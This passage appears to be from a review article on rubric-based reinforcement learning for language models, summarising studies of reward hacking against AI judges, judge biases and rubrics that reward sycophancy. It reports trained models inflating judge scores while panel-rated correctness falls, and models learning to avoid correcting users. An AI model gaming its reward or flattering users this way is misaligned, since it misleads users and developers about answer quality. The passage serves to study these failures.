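The relevant rubric item measures how much a recommendation depends on the person's gender, but not which gender gets which job, so no weight on it can specifically reward stereotypes. The comparison somewhat favoured the rubric, because the team fitted its weights to the biased rankings and also to 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects. Sycophancy is harder to keep out this way, because if the rubric has an item that a developer can use to penalise sycophancy, fitting can also give that item a weight that rewards it.

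### Exploiting the judge and the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of stronger optimisation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At Scale AI, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One AI judge supplied the reward, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked its decisions.

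With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Early in the medical training, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and by the end it rejected 65%. The judge often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, or credited an answer with a claim it didn't make. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected 15 to 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend.

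A stronger judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. After medical training with that judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. AI judges often favour long answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain why the panel preferred the shorter originals.

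About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% went to checking for errors or other faults. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. This imbalance probably contributed to the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing it would help. The rubric based on Claude's constitution lists many faults to avoid, though a model could still learn to score well through faults it leaves out.

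### Biases in judges and in the written standard

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. As with human ratings, averaging more judgments reduces only the noise, and using several judges reduces bias only where their biases differ. If three judges overrate a flattering answer by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 points, their average still overrates it by 0.4. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that combining judges does not remove the biases they share, and that discarding answers on which judges disagree may throw out cases where only one judge flagged a safety problem.

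Another bias matters particularly when a company uses its own models as judges. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family even under objective criteria, marking wrong answers as satisfactory up to 50% of the time. To detect such problems, a stronger judge from another family can regrade the answers during training, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), though that judge can also be wrong.

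Written standards can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric to promote it and another to promote its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

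The Meta team trained a small Llama model separately on each rubric. Models trained to promote the values failed to challenge claims that needed correction 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The effect was small but went in the same direction for all 20 values, and the gap between promoting and opposite rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 after 1,000. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is. Some of these judges were following standards that rewarded sycophancy, whereas Gemma had favoured it despite a standard that discouraged it.

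Human judgments don't all share the same bias either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined cases where users made false moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena votes, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a collection of choices by annotators in five countries, people preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points. The two collections contain different conversations, but the contrast suggests that developers may be able to reduce the bias by changing who rates answers and what they ask raters to judge.

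### Who chooses the weights

Han and colleagues at Meta objected that ordinary annotators' guidelines impose researchers' idea of a good answer on users. That objection applies more strongly to a rubric, because developers choose its items and can set their weights directly. In *From Constitutions to Control*, raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones shifted the models' political answers across a range about as wide as its researchers found among existing models. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more useful but also more willing to help with harmful requests. The constitution doesn't specify an exact balance, so someone has to choose one.

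A rubric makes that choice easier to inspect, but users can inspect it only if the developer publishes the weights. Users may also care about things the rubric omits, such as whether an explanation feels patronising. A developer could keep some of the users' influence by fitting the weights to their ratings while restricting the weights' signs. Users would then help decide how much clarity matters compared with detail, but their ratings could not give sycophancy a positive weight. *From Constitutions to Control* notes that developers could estimate the weights from human preferences, but its experiments used only AI rankings.
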